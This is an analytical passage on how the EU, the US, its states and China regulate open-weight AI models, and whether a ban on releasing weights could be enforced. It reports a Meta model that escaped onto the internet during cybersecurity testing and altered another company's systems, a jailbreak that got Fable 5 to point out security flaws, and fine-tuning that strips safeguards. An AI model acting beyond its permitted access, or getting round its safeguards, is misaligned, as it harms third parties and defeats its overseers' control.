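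A provider of an open-source model does not have to prepare the two kinds of documentation or appoint a representative, but must still have the copyright policy and publish the data summary. To qualify for this exemption, the provider must publish the model's weights, architecture and information on use, under a licence that lets anyone use, change and share the model for free. The law firm Slaughter and May's *What do the open source exemptions for GPAI models mean for you?* lists terms that disqualify a licence, such as limiting the model to research or non-commercial use, or requiring a further licence from companies with more than a certain number of users. A model can therefore have public weights and still not qualify.

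The exemption also does not apply to models that pose systemic risk. The AI Act presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, and the Commission can designate a model below that threshold if its abilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will, and may argue that the model does not pose systemic risk. Unless the Commission agrees, the provider must evaluate the model, including by attacking it as a hostile user would, and must reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

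Critics consider the 10²⁵ threshold out of date. In *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in April that tens of models would probably cross it within months, and that the Commission had not committed to an update despite urging from experts and EU governments. Raising the threshold would exempt models that are no longer near the frontier from the presumption, but it would also exempt capable models that use compute more efficiently. For open weights, the power to designate individual models may matter more because it doesn't depend on compute.

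The rules do little about people who modify a model after release. The Commission treats someone who fine-tunes a model as a new provider only if the fine-tuning uses more than a third of the original training compute. This spares small companies a lot of paperwork, but it also exempts someone who strips a model's safeguards, because doing so takes far less compute.

Developers can follow a voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply. *Beyond the Binary* notes that, because open-weight models are hard to monitor after release, the Code encourages safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to later users. Following the Code does not create a legal presumption of compliance. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026, only harmonised European standards can do that, and the Commission has not yet requested any for general-purpose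 models.

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict their access to the European market and fine providers, wherever they are headquartered, up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

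So far the Commission has mostly asked questions. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In November it pressed OpenAI and Anthropic for details of safety incidents, all involving closed models. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, describes an open letter that month whose signatories want the Commission to use its full powers, up to removing models from the market. They also want it to be able to check providers' claims about their compute and test results, because the most demanding duties now depend on providers' own declarations.

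A 2026 amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed rules for high-risk uses of AI to December 2027 and August 2028 but did not delay enforcement against general-purpose models. It also added a ban, effective 2 December, that concerns the best-documented harm from open weights. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), a report in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, describes the ban as covering AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual content without the consent of the person shown. The AI Act's separate exemption for open-source AI systems doesn't cover prohibited practices, so the ban still applies to such systems when they are published under an open licence.

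### The US federal government

No US federal law restricts the release of model weights in general. In 2024, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the Commerce Department, recommended that the government monitor the risks but not restrict open weights for the time being. It also advised the government to collect evidence, set thresholds for action and keep the ability to intervene later.

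The assumptions behind that advice are out of date. A chapter of the report, NTIA's *Geopolitical Considerations*, described many American open models as more advanced than most closed models developed abroad. NTIA worried that rival states would use American weights to strengthen their armed forces and evade chip export controls, and hoped that other countries would build on American models. The strongest open-weight models are now Chinese, so an American restriction on release would cover a smaller share of the frontier than in 2024. NTIA's advice to keep gathering evidence still holds.

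*White House to host meeting on new AI review regime* (2026) reports that, under a US executive order signed on 2 June 2026, companies may let officials examine their strongest frontier models during the last 30 days before launch. The order gives the government no authority to approve or block a launch, as Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) points out. Officials completed the detailed framework for these reviews in August but had still not published it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

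The framework excludes open-weight models made by American companies, as Hess (2026), in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*, and other journalists reported. According to Ramkumar (2026), in *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*, it applies only to closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking abilities, so it also excludes Chinese open-weight models. MacCarthy attributes the exemption partly to a campaign by Nvidia and a trade group for smaller companies. They feared that officials would soon restrict Chinese open models in retaliation for alleged distillation of American ones.

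MacCarthy shows the effect with two versions of a Meta model. During cybersecurity tests, the closed Muse Spark 1.1 got onto the internet through a testing firm's mistake and altered another company's systems. Meta then planned to publish the weights of the next version, Muse Spark 1.2, which the exemption would exclude from the review. If the review is meant to find dangerous abilities before launch, it makes little sense to exempt a release that nobody can withdraw. One defence is that nominally voluntary reviews put real pressure on companies, and that without the exemption American open-weight developers would carry a burden their Chinese rivals escape. That is a concern about competition, and it isn't evidence that the exempted models are safer.

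### California, New York and Illinois

American states have gone further than the federal government, though California's governor vetoed an early attempt, SB 1047, in September 2024. The bill would have required developers of very large models to take precautions against catastrophic harm and to be able to shut a model down. Nobel and colleagues write that developers of open-weight frontier models could not have met its monitoring and post-release duties. Late amendments had limited the shutdown duty to copies the developer controlled, so the bill was less of an outright ban than its critics often suggested. It would still have left developers unsure how far they were responsible for what others did with their weights. In his veto message, the governor objected that the bill covered models based on their cost and size, regardless of whether anyone used them in risky settings.

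After the veto, an expert report for the state emphasised transparency. Senator Scott Wiener, the sponsor of SB 1047, then rewrote a second bill, SB 53, to emphasise it too (MultiState, *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*). SB 53 became law in 2025 and took effect in January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold, and places extra duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025).

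Every developer of such a model must publish a transparency report when it releases the model. Larger developers must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. ETO AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that the model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. SB 53 does not set a safety standard that models must meet or require permission to release them, so a developer can publish weights and still comply.

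Legislators weakened the bill before passing it. According to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, they dropped independent audits, raised the revenue threshold from $100 million and excluded all models below the compute threshold. They also removed the attorney general's power to adjust which developers the law covers. Instead, the state's technology department sends the legislature recommendations each year, so updating the thresholds requires a new law.

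New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) reports that large frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue must publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. A similar Illinois law, SB 315, takes effect at the same time and includes the audit requirement that California dropped. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028.

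California's threshold probably misses most of the labs that publish the strongest weights. Training Kimi K2.5 took about one-seventeenth of the 10²⁶ operations needed to reach it. A model with 100 billion active weights would have to train on about 167 trillion tokens to reach the threshold, around eleven times as many as DeepSeek-V3 used. Newer models such as Kimi K3.1 Pro and Amazon's Ergo are larger, and one of them may have passed it, but outsiders often have to guess how much computation was used in training.

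The revenue threshold matters less than the compute threshold. Amazon, Alibaba and Tencent earn far more than $500 million a year, but under SB 53 their revenue adds duties only if one of their models exceeds the compute threshold. Their closed models make OpenAI and Google the kind of company the law was written for, but neither needs a transparency report for an open model it trains with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. The state laws therefore mainly affect companies that keep their strongest weights private.

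### China

China's main generative AI regulation, in force since August 2023, governs services offered to the public in mainland China. Providers of services that could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register with the authorities. *Beyond the Binary* notes that the rules apply to both open and closed models, and focus more on content, intellectual property and users' rights than on the dangers specific to advanced AI. Because the regulation covers public services within China, it applies more directly to a lab's Chinese chatbot than to weights the lab uploads to a foreign website.

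In 2024, the standards body TC260 published more detailed security requirements for generative AI services. These called for companies that build a service on someone else's model to choose one already registered with the authorities. They also set two minimum scores: a model should refuse at least 95% of a set of questions that it ought to refuse, and at least 90% of a sample of its other answers should be acceptable. Many of the risks listed in the requirements concern political content. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* (2025) covers a wider range of risks, including flaws inherited from open-source base models and criminals' use of such models to train malicious ones. The framework is guidance, however, and does not require a model to pass a hacking or biology test before its developer publishes the weights.

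Chinese officials also have informal power. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, writes that the government can stop Chinese companies from releasing weights by legal or other means. He infers that officials did not see DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 as an unacceptable risk. In a July speech, President Xi Jinping called for encouraging "open source and openness", but also for security, controllability and better protection against loss of control. Webster doubts that fear of dissidents will lead to a clampdown, because the state already watches its domestic internet closely. He thinks a cyber threat to Chinese interests is a more likely cause.

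On 16 October 2026 China's commerce ministry proposed a more formal control. *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports that the draft would place export controls on 23 AI technologies, including ones that involve models, agents and computing clusters. The controls would cover deploying restricted models overseas, but not foreigners' use of a model through a website, app or programming interface. Technology already public through open-source releases or papers would be exempt, and exports of open-source technology would get simplified licensing. The ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse.

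The open-source exemption protects weights that are already on the internet, so a company abroad could go on copying an older Kimi or Qwen model. A new model is not public before its release, so if its technology is on the list, its developer may need a licence to publish it, even if a simplified one. The draft could therefore require licences for new open weights in China, which publishes the strongest ones. How this would work depends on the final list and on how quickly officials approve applications. Until then, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (ChinaTalk, 2026). Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro less than three weeks after the draft appeared, so the proposal has not halted frontier releases.

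### One release under three sets of rules

Suppose a Chinese lab with an annual turnover of €700 million trains a model with 100 billion active weights on 40 trillion tokens. Its training compute is

6 × (100 × 10⁹) × (40 × 10¹²) = 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations.

The lab plans to publish the weights on Hugging Face and to run a chatbot in China. Its licence requires companies with more than 100 million monthly users to ask for separate permission.

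In the EU, the lab can do this calculation before training begins, so the two weeks it has to notify the Commission may start months before the release. It may argue that its model falls short of the most advanced ones, but that will be difficult if it advertises frontier performance. If the argument fails, it must appoint a representative, write both sets of documentation, adopt a copyright policy, summarise its training data, test the model against attack and reduce the systemic risks it finds. It must also protect the weights from theft, though this is useful only until it releases them. A serious breach could cost it 3% of turnover, or €21 million.

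The lab has no duties under California's SB 53, whatever its revenue, because its model used less than a quarter of the compute needed for the law to apply. The table shows how the duties would change if the lab had used more or less compute.

| Training compute | EU duties | California duties |
|---|---|---|
| 6 × 10²⁴ | The five basic duties. With a fully open licence, only the copyright policy and data summary | None |
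| 2.4 × 10²⁵ | The five basic duties, plus notification, evaluation, risk reduction, incident reports and security | None |
| 1.2 × 10²⁶ | The same | Risk framework, transparency report and incident reports |

The first row assumes that the Commission does not designate the model. An efficient lab's model could fall in that row even if it is as capable as a rival's model in the second.

In China, the lab's obligations do not depend on training compute. The lab needs a security assessment and registration for its chatbot, and officials will look closely at what the chatbot says about politics. Before uploading the model to Hugging Face, the lab must also register the upload if the draft list covers the model's technology, and it may need a simplified export licence under the final rules. If it does, officials could stop the release by refusing the licence. In Europe and California, the lab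 does not need anyone's approval to upload the model.

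## Can a restriction on releasing weights be enforced?

A law against publishing certain weights works only if officials can find someone to enforce it against and can tell when that person breaks it. They could try to enforce it at seven control points, stages at which a government or company can stop an activity or attach conditions to it: the supply of chips and data centres, training, the decision to publish, the platforms that host the file, copying between users, the cloud providers that run the model, and the businesses that build on it. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still help after a developer has lost control of its weights, but only at the right chokepoints.

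### Chips, training and the decision to publish

A few suppliers make the chips for training large models, so a government with power over them can demand licences, sales records and inspections of data centres. The quantities are hard to hide. Take the Chinese lab in the earlier example, whose model needed 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, training takes

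2.4 × 10²⁵ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 6 × 10¹⁰ chip-seconds,

or about 7,700 chips running for 90 days. The lab could not easily buy that many in secret, but it could buy them through a foreign subsidiary or rent time in someone else's data centre. A chip control is also indifferent to openness, since it slows a lab that sells access to its model as much as one that publishes the weights.

At the training stage, officials could compel the lab itself or the cloud company that rents it chips. The cloud company can see how many chips a customer uses and for how long. In its *AI Diffusion Rule* (2025), the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls, warned cloud companies that they might be aiding an illegal export if they helped a customer from outside a short list of mostly allied countries train a very large model. The companies were to ask whether the customer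 planned to take the weights abroad. This control fails when a lab trains on its own machines in a country that does not enforce the rule. It also misses people who start from a published model, because fine-tuning takes too little computing to stand out.

The decision to publish is the most promising place to intervene. Only about ten companies produce frontier weights, and they announce their releases, so a regulator can learn of them without surveillance. But once Moonshot has published a new Kimi model, it is too late to intervene, so a useful law has to require notice beforehand. Congress could forbid Amazon to publish its next model, but it has no jurisdiction over Moonshot and can only threaten the company's access to American chips and customers. A rule on developers also does nothing about an insider or a thief who posts the weights, as someone did with Meta's first LLaMA in 2023.

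### Copying the file and running the model

Once the weights are public, a government could next compel the platforms that host them. MacCarthy points out that US law can reach Hugging Face as well as Amazon, Google and Microsoft, whose servers many people would use to run a large model. A platform can remove a file by name and check new uploads against a digital fingerprint of the original. But a fine-tuned or compressed copy has a different fingerprint, and anyone can upload it under another name or to a site in another country. Removal also doesn't affect copies that people have already downloaded.

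When users copy the file among themselves, there is no company left to compel, and an authority would have to monitor private connections or search people's disks. Kimi K3 is a useful test because it is among the largest open-weight models, with 2.8 trillion weights. At 4 bits each, the file is

2.8 × 10¹² × 4 ÷ 8 = 1.4 × 10¹² bytes,

or 1.4 terabytes. Over a connection of 1 gigabit per second, it takes 11,200 seconds to copy, a little over three hours. From outside, an encrypted transfer of that size looks much like a company's nightly backup. Two people who meet can exchange the same file on a disk.

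Moonshot published the model at close to four bits per weight, so the example does not depend on a degraded copy. Moonshot's model card, *Kimi K3*, lists the format as MXFP4, and NVIDIA notes that Moonshot adapted the later stages of training to it. MXFP4 stores each weight in 4 bits and adds an 8-bit scaling factor for every block of 32 weights, for an average of 4.25 bits per weight. If the whole model uses this format, it takes up about 1.49 terabytes.

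Running the model takes much more equipment. Nvidia's H200, a chip built for AI work, has 141 gigabytes of memory, so it takes at least ten to hold the model's 1.4 terabytes. The model needs more memory for the text it is working on, and serving many people at once takes many more chips.

| Model and format | File size | Copying time at 1 gigabit per second | H200s needed to hold it |
|---|---|---|---|
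| Kimi K3, 4 bits per weight | 1.4 TB | 3.1 hours | 10 |
| Kimi K3, MXFP4 | 1.49 TB | 3.3 hours | 11 |
| Kimi K3, compressed to 2.5 bits | 0.88 TB | 1.9 hours | 7 |
| Qwen 3.8 (27 billion weights), 4 bits | 13.5 GB | Under 2 minutes | 1 |

Copying is therefore easy to hide, but large-scale use is harder to hide. A service with thousands of customers needs racks of chips, a lot of electricity, a way to take payment and a way for customers to find it. A single criminal group needs none of this. It could rent a dozen accelerators, which is a small order for a cloud provider, or do without them if it can accept slow output. Kimi K3 uses 104 billion of its weights for each token, or about 52 gigabytes at 4 bits per weight. A server that reads 500 gigabytes per second from ordinary memory could produce at most about ten tokens per second, which is slow but usable.

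Compression further reduces the hardware needed to run a model. *Kimi-K3-Cubic-2.5Bit*, a version made by volunteers, stores the model at about 2.5 bits per weight, which probably makes it somewhat less capable. It fits in one server with eight H200s, while the original needs two. Small models such as Qwen 3.8 run on a single consumer graphics card. If Epoch AI is right that models of that size match frontier abilities within a year, controlling large computers delays the private use of any given ability by about a year but does not prevent it.

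### Cloud providers and business users

Cloud providers that sell access to an open-weight model by name have to advertise it, so officials can find it as easily as customers can. Usage is also partly visible through OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many models. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI Industry?* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) reports that Chinese open-weight models rose from less than 2% of OpenRouter's traffic in late 2024 to roughly 61% of usage among the top models in 2026. An order to stop hosting these models would quickly affect American providers. An essay in the legal publication Lawfare describes talk of making companies liable for hosting Chinese models, and the US Treasury secretary has said sanctions are "on the table".

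The control is much weaker when a customer rents bare chips and loads their own files. The provider would have to inspect customers' private data to find a forbidden model, and encryption can prevent this. A law could make providers verify the identity of anyone who rents many chips, but the threshold would have to be very low to catch a customer who needs only ten chips. Customers can also go to providers in countries that have no such law.

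Businesses are the easiest users to control, but they are also the least likely to carry out an attack. They have addresses, auditors and contracts they could lose, and a government can write a ban into its purchasing terms, as the House chairmen proposed for Chinese models.

Even a business willing to comply may not know which models it uses. After the June 2026 order against two Anthropic models, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised companies in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* to check model names, aliases, routing rules, fallback settings and suppliers' documentation for hidden connections to the models. That was an easy case, because one supplier had already switched both models off. With open weights, a software supplier can fine-tune a model, rename it and run it inside its own product. Graylin and Rosenwasser note that Singapore's national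 model builds on Alibaba's Qwen, as does K2-Think from the United Arab Emirates. A ban on Qwen would have to define how much retraining is needed before a model no longer counts as Qwen.

### US export control and published weights

Export controls are federal regulations that restrict the movement of goods, services, technology and information across borders (Cremean, 2026). BIS first extended them to model weights in a January 2025 rule. National Law Review's *The Parting Blow* (2025) explains that the rule covered closed models trained with 10²⁶ operations or more. A company needed a licence to send such weights to any country, which BIS would normally grant for the listed countries and refuse for others. The rule also covered weights made abroad if the developer had trained them on chips subject to US control.

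Published models were exempt because the export regulations do not cover published software and technology. Models that other people derived from published ones were also exempt, unless the extra training was very large (at least 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations). BIS also exempted any closed model trained with less compute than the most compute-intensive published model. Each open release that set a new record for training compute would therefore have exempted more closed models.

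According to *The Open-Weight Paradox*, BIS exempted open weights because it judged that their benefits outweighed their risks at the time. The exemption also made practical sense, since there is little point in requiring a licence to export a file that anyone abroad can download. But it also covered the act of publishing, so an American lab that needed a licence to send its weights to one customer in China could have published them to everyone in China without one.

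The rule on weights never took effect in practice. In May 2025, around the compliance deadline, the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the rule and would not enforce it. A year later, BIS (2026) still referred to this as a non-enforcement policy in its guidance.

Licences for open weights would also fit badly with the purpose of export control, which depends on who receives something and where. An essay in Just Security argues that licences would end open access by forcing developers to check every user's identity, and would do little about misuse inside the United States.

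### The order against Mythos 5 and Fable 5

A closed model is far easier to withdraw. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5, its two strongest models. They share an underlying model, but Fable 5 has more safeguards and was available to the public. Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference* reports that the order was based on a jailbreak, a way around the safeguards, which got the model to point out security flaws in code and once to show how someone could exploit one.

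According to a company statement quoted in Willison (2026), the order also applied inside the United States, even to Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. On 26 June the government let selected American companies and agencies use Mythos 5, and on 30 June it lifted the order, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). Fable 5 returned the next day with a new safety filter that the Commerce Department's AI laboratory had tested.

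An order sent by letter to one company stopped the use of two models worldwide within about a day. The day after the order, Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.2 and promoted it as a model that customers anywhere could run on their own hardware. A similar order to Z.ai could not have disabled the copies customers had downloaded. Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that the order made foreign customers distrust American services, so the ease of controlling closed models may increase demand for open ones.

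The order had a quick effect, but its legal basis was questionable. Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which lets BIS tell a particular company that it now needs a licence. The letter cited a rule on military-intelligence users from countries such as Russia and China, yet it covered all foreign nationals. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* also questions whether using a hosted model counts as an export. The user sends a prompt and receives an answer, but not the weights or code, and BIS has long classed cloud computing as a service outside its regulations.

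Commerce could answer that users can extract a model's abilities through distillation. The essay replies that the same regulations exclude object code, the machine-readable form of a program, from the rule on releases to foreigners within the United States, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. However, it accepts that giving a foreigner the weights themselves is probably a release of technology. US export law therefore fits weights best while they are secret. It fits hosted access poorly, and the present exemption excludes published weights entirely.

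### Do chip rules and action against distillation slow Chinese labs?

Even if the United States cannot stop a Chinese lab from publishing a model, it can try to limit what the lab can train. The Washington think tank FDD (2025) argues that well-designed controls on chips delay and degrade China's ability to build frontier AI. Graylin and Rosenwasser answer that the gap between American and Chinese models narrowed during three years of tightening restrictions. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that the controls appear to limit Chinese companies' computing power, but that labs such as DeepSeek have adapted with more efficient methods.

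Chinese labs might have caught up sooner without the controls, so a narrowing gap does not prove that the controls had no effect. The controls also failed to block all restricted chips. Quartz (2026) reports that Chinese companies with operations in countries such as Malaysia may have obtained Nvidia's Blackwell chips through subsidiaries without the required licences. BIS responded in May 2026 by restating that companies headquartered in China need a licence wherever they take delivery.

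The US and China also kept changing their policies. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* describes a January 2026 rule under which BIS would consider exports of the H200 to China case by case instead of normally refusing them. Beijing then discouraged its labs from buying the chip, to build demand for Chinese ones. The record so far is therefore better evidence about loose, shifting controls than about strict ones.

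A lab can also rent chips in an overseas data centre without importing any. To address this, the January rule made safeguards on remote access a condition of approval for the chips it covered.

A lab that lost its rented chips might release models less often and fall further behind the best closed models. Kimi K3.1 Pro came out about two months behind them. If Moonshot took six months to replace it, and no other lab released a better open model first, the lag of open models would peak at about eight months. If it took twelve, the lag would peak at about fourteen. Both replacement times are illustrative.

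Chip controls may also encourage open release. A lab that lacks the chips to serve millions of customers has more reason to let other companies run its models. Graylin and Rosenwasser suggest that American restrictions pushed China to build a cheaper, open and self-sufficient industry and then give its models away. If so, the controls could weaken Chinese models while keeping them open.

Developers of closed models can act first against distillation. They can look for and close accounts that send huge numbers of systematic questions, and they can show less of a model's reasoning. A lab that wants to distill the model can respond by spreading its questions over many accounts or buying answers from resellers, and the developer cannot see what the lab does with the answers. If the lab distills another open-weight model instead, that model's developer has no record of it.

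Governments can add penalties. In *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, Uren (July 2026) expected the Trump administration to put some Chinese technology companies on the Entity List. American companies need a licence to supply controlled goods to companies on the list. Being listed could cut off a lab's access to chips, but it would not in itself forbid anyone to download the lab's weights, because the list restricts exports to the lab, not imports from it.

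We have less evidence about the effect of these measures than about chip rules. Anthropic has repeatedly warned that foreign labs, including DeepSeek, extracted abilities from its models by systematically questioning them, a practice known as distillation. Such attempts suggest that the labs found distillation worthwhile, but they don't show how much slower the labs would progress without it.

### Are weights protected speech?

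The First Amendment to the US Constitution is another obstacle for American lawmakers. It protects freedom of speech, and courts are especially suspicious of a prior restraint, which is a government order or licensing scheme that blocks speech before it is published. If weights count as speech, requiring a licence to release them would be a prior restraint.

The main precedents come from the 1990s, when the United States controlled the export of encryption software. Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption method called Snuffle, and the State Department refused permission for both his source code and his academic paper. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, recounts that a trial court and then an appeals panel ruled for Bernstein. The panel reasoned that cryptographers express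 ideas in source code much as mathematicians do in equations. It limited its ruling to source code and did not rule on object code.

The appeals court later withdrew the panel's opinion so that more of its judges could rehear the case, and the government settled before they ruled. The opinion therefore has no legal force, although other courts have often cited it. In Junger v. Daley (2000), a different appeals court also held that the First Amendment protects encryption source code. But in 2001, a court upheld a ban on publishing DVD-decryption code even though it accepted that the code was speech, because the ban was aimed at what the code did and not at any idea it expressed.

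Design files for 3D-printed guns led to a similar dispute. In 2016 a federal appeals court left a restriction on distributing them in place while the case continued, though one judge dissented and cited the DVD ruling. In 2020 the Commerce Department amended its rules so that certain files ready for use in gun-making machines stay under export control even when someone posts them online. Officials could do the same for weights by narrowing the exemption for published technology, though they would have to defend the change in court.

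Rozenshtein argues that weights differ from source code because people do not use them to communicate. They are billions of numbers that determine what a machine computes, and even a skilled engineer cannot read them. He allows for exceptions, such as publishing weights as a protest against regulation. An opposing essay in Lawfare argues that language models are built from human expression and are themselves a form of "pure speech". On that view, a restriction would have to pass strict scrutiny, a test that requires a compelling purpose and a narrowly drawn rule. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* calls the free-speech case against California's SB 1047 "quite weak", though its writers disagreed about the bill itself.

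Rozenshtein has the better argument about the file itself, since the reasoning in Bernstein's case depended on people being able to read source code. That does not settle what a court would do. In *Governing AI R&D* (2025), Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably does not protect weights, but still classify limits on open release as an administrative prior restraint. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (October 2026), Vagle calls the question unclear and advises lawmakers to build free-speech protections into any licensing system regardless.

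In Freedman v. Maryland (1965), a film censorship case, the Supreme Court held that a censor must decide quickly, carry the burden of proof, and face prompt review by a judge. A licence with those protections that depended on a model's measured ability to hack or help make weapons would have a fair chance of surviving a court challenge, and a much better chance than a general ban on publishing weights.

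### Would a leaky ban still reduce harm?

MacCarthy argues that a ban would be useful even if criminals ignored it. He notes that governments outlaw guns, copyright infringement and child sexual abuse material even though some people break those laws. In his view, models banned for failing a safety test would still circulate illegally, but ordinary companies and users would mostly avoid them.

Copyright is the closest of his comparisons because it also restricts files that anyone can copy easily. Decades of enforcement have made pirated films less convenient to find, but they are still widely available. How much this inconvenience reduces harm depends on who causes the harm.

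Casual users with ordinary computers make most of the sexual images created without consent. Many of them would give up if the major platforms stopped offering tuned image models, so even a ban that some people evade could prevent a lot of abuse. A ban would do less to stop hacking, because a state-backed group can store a 1.4-terabyte model file and already has the chips to run it, while a hospital's security team would obey the ban and lose access to the model.

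For a rare catastrophe, people often object that one evader is enough. That is true, but fewer evaders still means less risk. Suppose that 100 people would misuse a model and each has an independent 1% chance of causing a disaster. The chance of at least one disaster is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

If 100 people each have an independent 1% chance of using an open-weight model in a successful attack, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 63%. A ban that stops 90 of them lowers it to 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or just under 10%. But if the ten who evade the ban are more capable and have a 5% chance each, the ban lowers the risk only from about 76% to 40%. These numbers are invented, but the second case is probably closer to reality, because determined people are more likely both to evade a ban and to succeed at an attack.

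MacCarthy also overstates how much criminals depend on companies that US law can reach. He writes that they would have to get the weights from a platform like Hugging Face or run them on a large American cloud, but they could copy the file privately and use their own machines. A ban that takes effect before publication avoids this problem because there is no public file to copy, but it works only until a lab elsewhere publishes an equally capable model. MacCarthy accepts that US law cannot easily reach companies and servers abroad, and he proposes cooperating with other governments, above all China's.

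## Could governments agree on a common rule?

MacCarthy proposes that governments cooperate on release rules. Whether they could depends on how many countries an agreement would need and what those countries want from open weights.

### Why one country outside an agreement matters

Partial cooperation partly solves many international problems. If the countries that produce half the world's carbon dioxide halve their emissions, the total falls by a quarter. Partial cooperation is less effective at restricting open weights, because a single release makes a model available to everyone, and a second release of an equally capable model adds little.

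Suppose that ten developers are each able to make a model that would be dangerous in public hands, and that each has an independent 10% chance of publishing one in a given year. The chance that at least one of them does is

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%.

If a rule binds seven of the ten and all seven obey, the other three can still publish, and the chance that at least one of them releases a dangerous model that year is 1 − 0.9³ ≈ 27%. The rule prevents 70% of the expected releases but cuts the yearly chance of at least one by only 58%, and the reduction is smaller over three years.

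| Developers bound by the rule | Chance of a release within one year | Chance within three years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65% | 96% |
| 7 of 10 | 27% | 61% |
| 9 of 10 | 10% | 27% |
| All 10 | 0% | 0% |

Each additional developer bound by the agreement lowers the risk by more than the one before. Binding the first of the ten lowers the one-year risk by about 4 percentage points, and binding the last lowers it by 10. A country that holds out until the end can therefore demand large concessions for joining. But even an agreement that binds only seven developers raises the average wait for the first release from about a year and a half to nearly four years, and defenders could use the extra time.

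The calculation treats the ten decisions as independent, but labs in the same country answer to the same government. Ferrari (2026) notes in *The best AI you can own is Chinese* that Alibaba had kept its largest models closed since late 2025. Days after President Xi Jinping praised open source in July, Alibaba said it would publish the weights of Qwen3.8-Max. The timing doesn't prove that the speech changed the company's mind, but Chinese labs have reason to follow official signals. If the three unbound labs always decided alike, the chance of a release would be 10% instead of 27%. An order from their government could cut that to zero or, if the government wanted the weights public, raise it to nearly 100%, in which case binding the other seven labs would achieve almost nothing.

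A rule may also change how the labs outside it behave. With seven rivals gone, the remaining three would be the only labs releasing the strongest open models. If that raised each lab's chance of publishing from 10% to 30%, the chance that at least one would publish would be 1 − 0.7³ ≈ 66%, slightly worse than with no rule. Each lab's chance could instead fall, because a lab with fewer rivals can more easily wait.

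If each of the seven bound developers also has a 1% chance of having its weights stolen and published, the 27% chance rises to 32%. One release can also lead to others by turning another lab into a capable developer. Ferrari reports that the American company Thinking Machines Lab used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to help train its open-weight model Inkling.

These percentages are invented, but even with different numbers, an agreement would have to cover the capable developers, wherever they are, and how many countries sign would matter much less. In late 2026 nearly all the companies that publish frontier weights are Chinese or American, and France's Mistral is the best-known exception. China and the United States could therefore cover most of the supply today, but they would soon need other governments to join, because the computing power needed to reach any given level of ability keeps falling.

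### What governments want from open weights

China's leaders want open models to spread while keeping control of them. Xi Jinping supported open source in his speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July (*Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*, 2026), but he also called for laws, monitoring and emergency systems to prevent malicious use and keep AI under human control. He asked other countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept", which is how Chinese officials usually describe American technology controls.

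Some listeners took the line on open source as a promise that Chinese companies would keep releasing open weights. Webster thinks they read too much into it, because the phrase dates from a 2017 government plan, before large language models existed. He still sees solid benefits for Beijing in open models, which put Chinese technology into workflows around the world, may bring customers to Chinese cloud companies, and undercut the high prices of American firms, whose government restricts China's access to chips.

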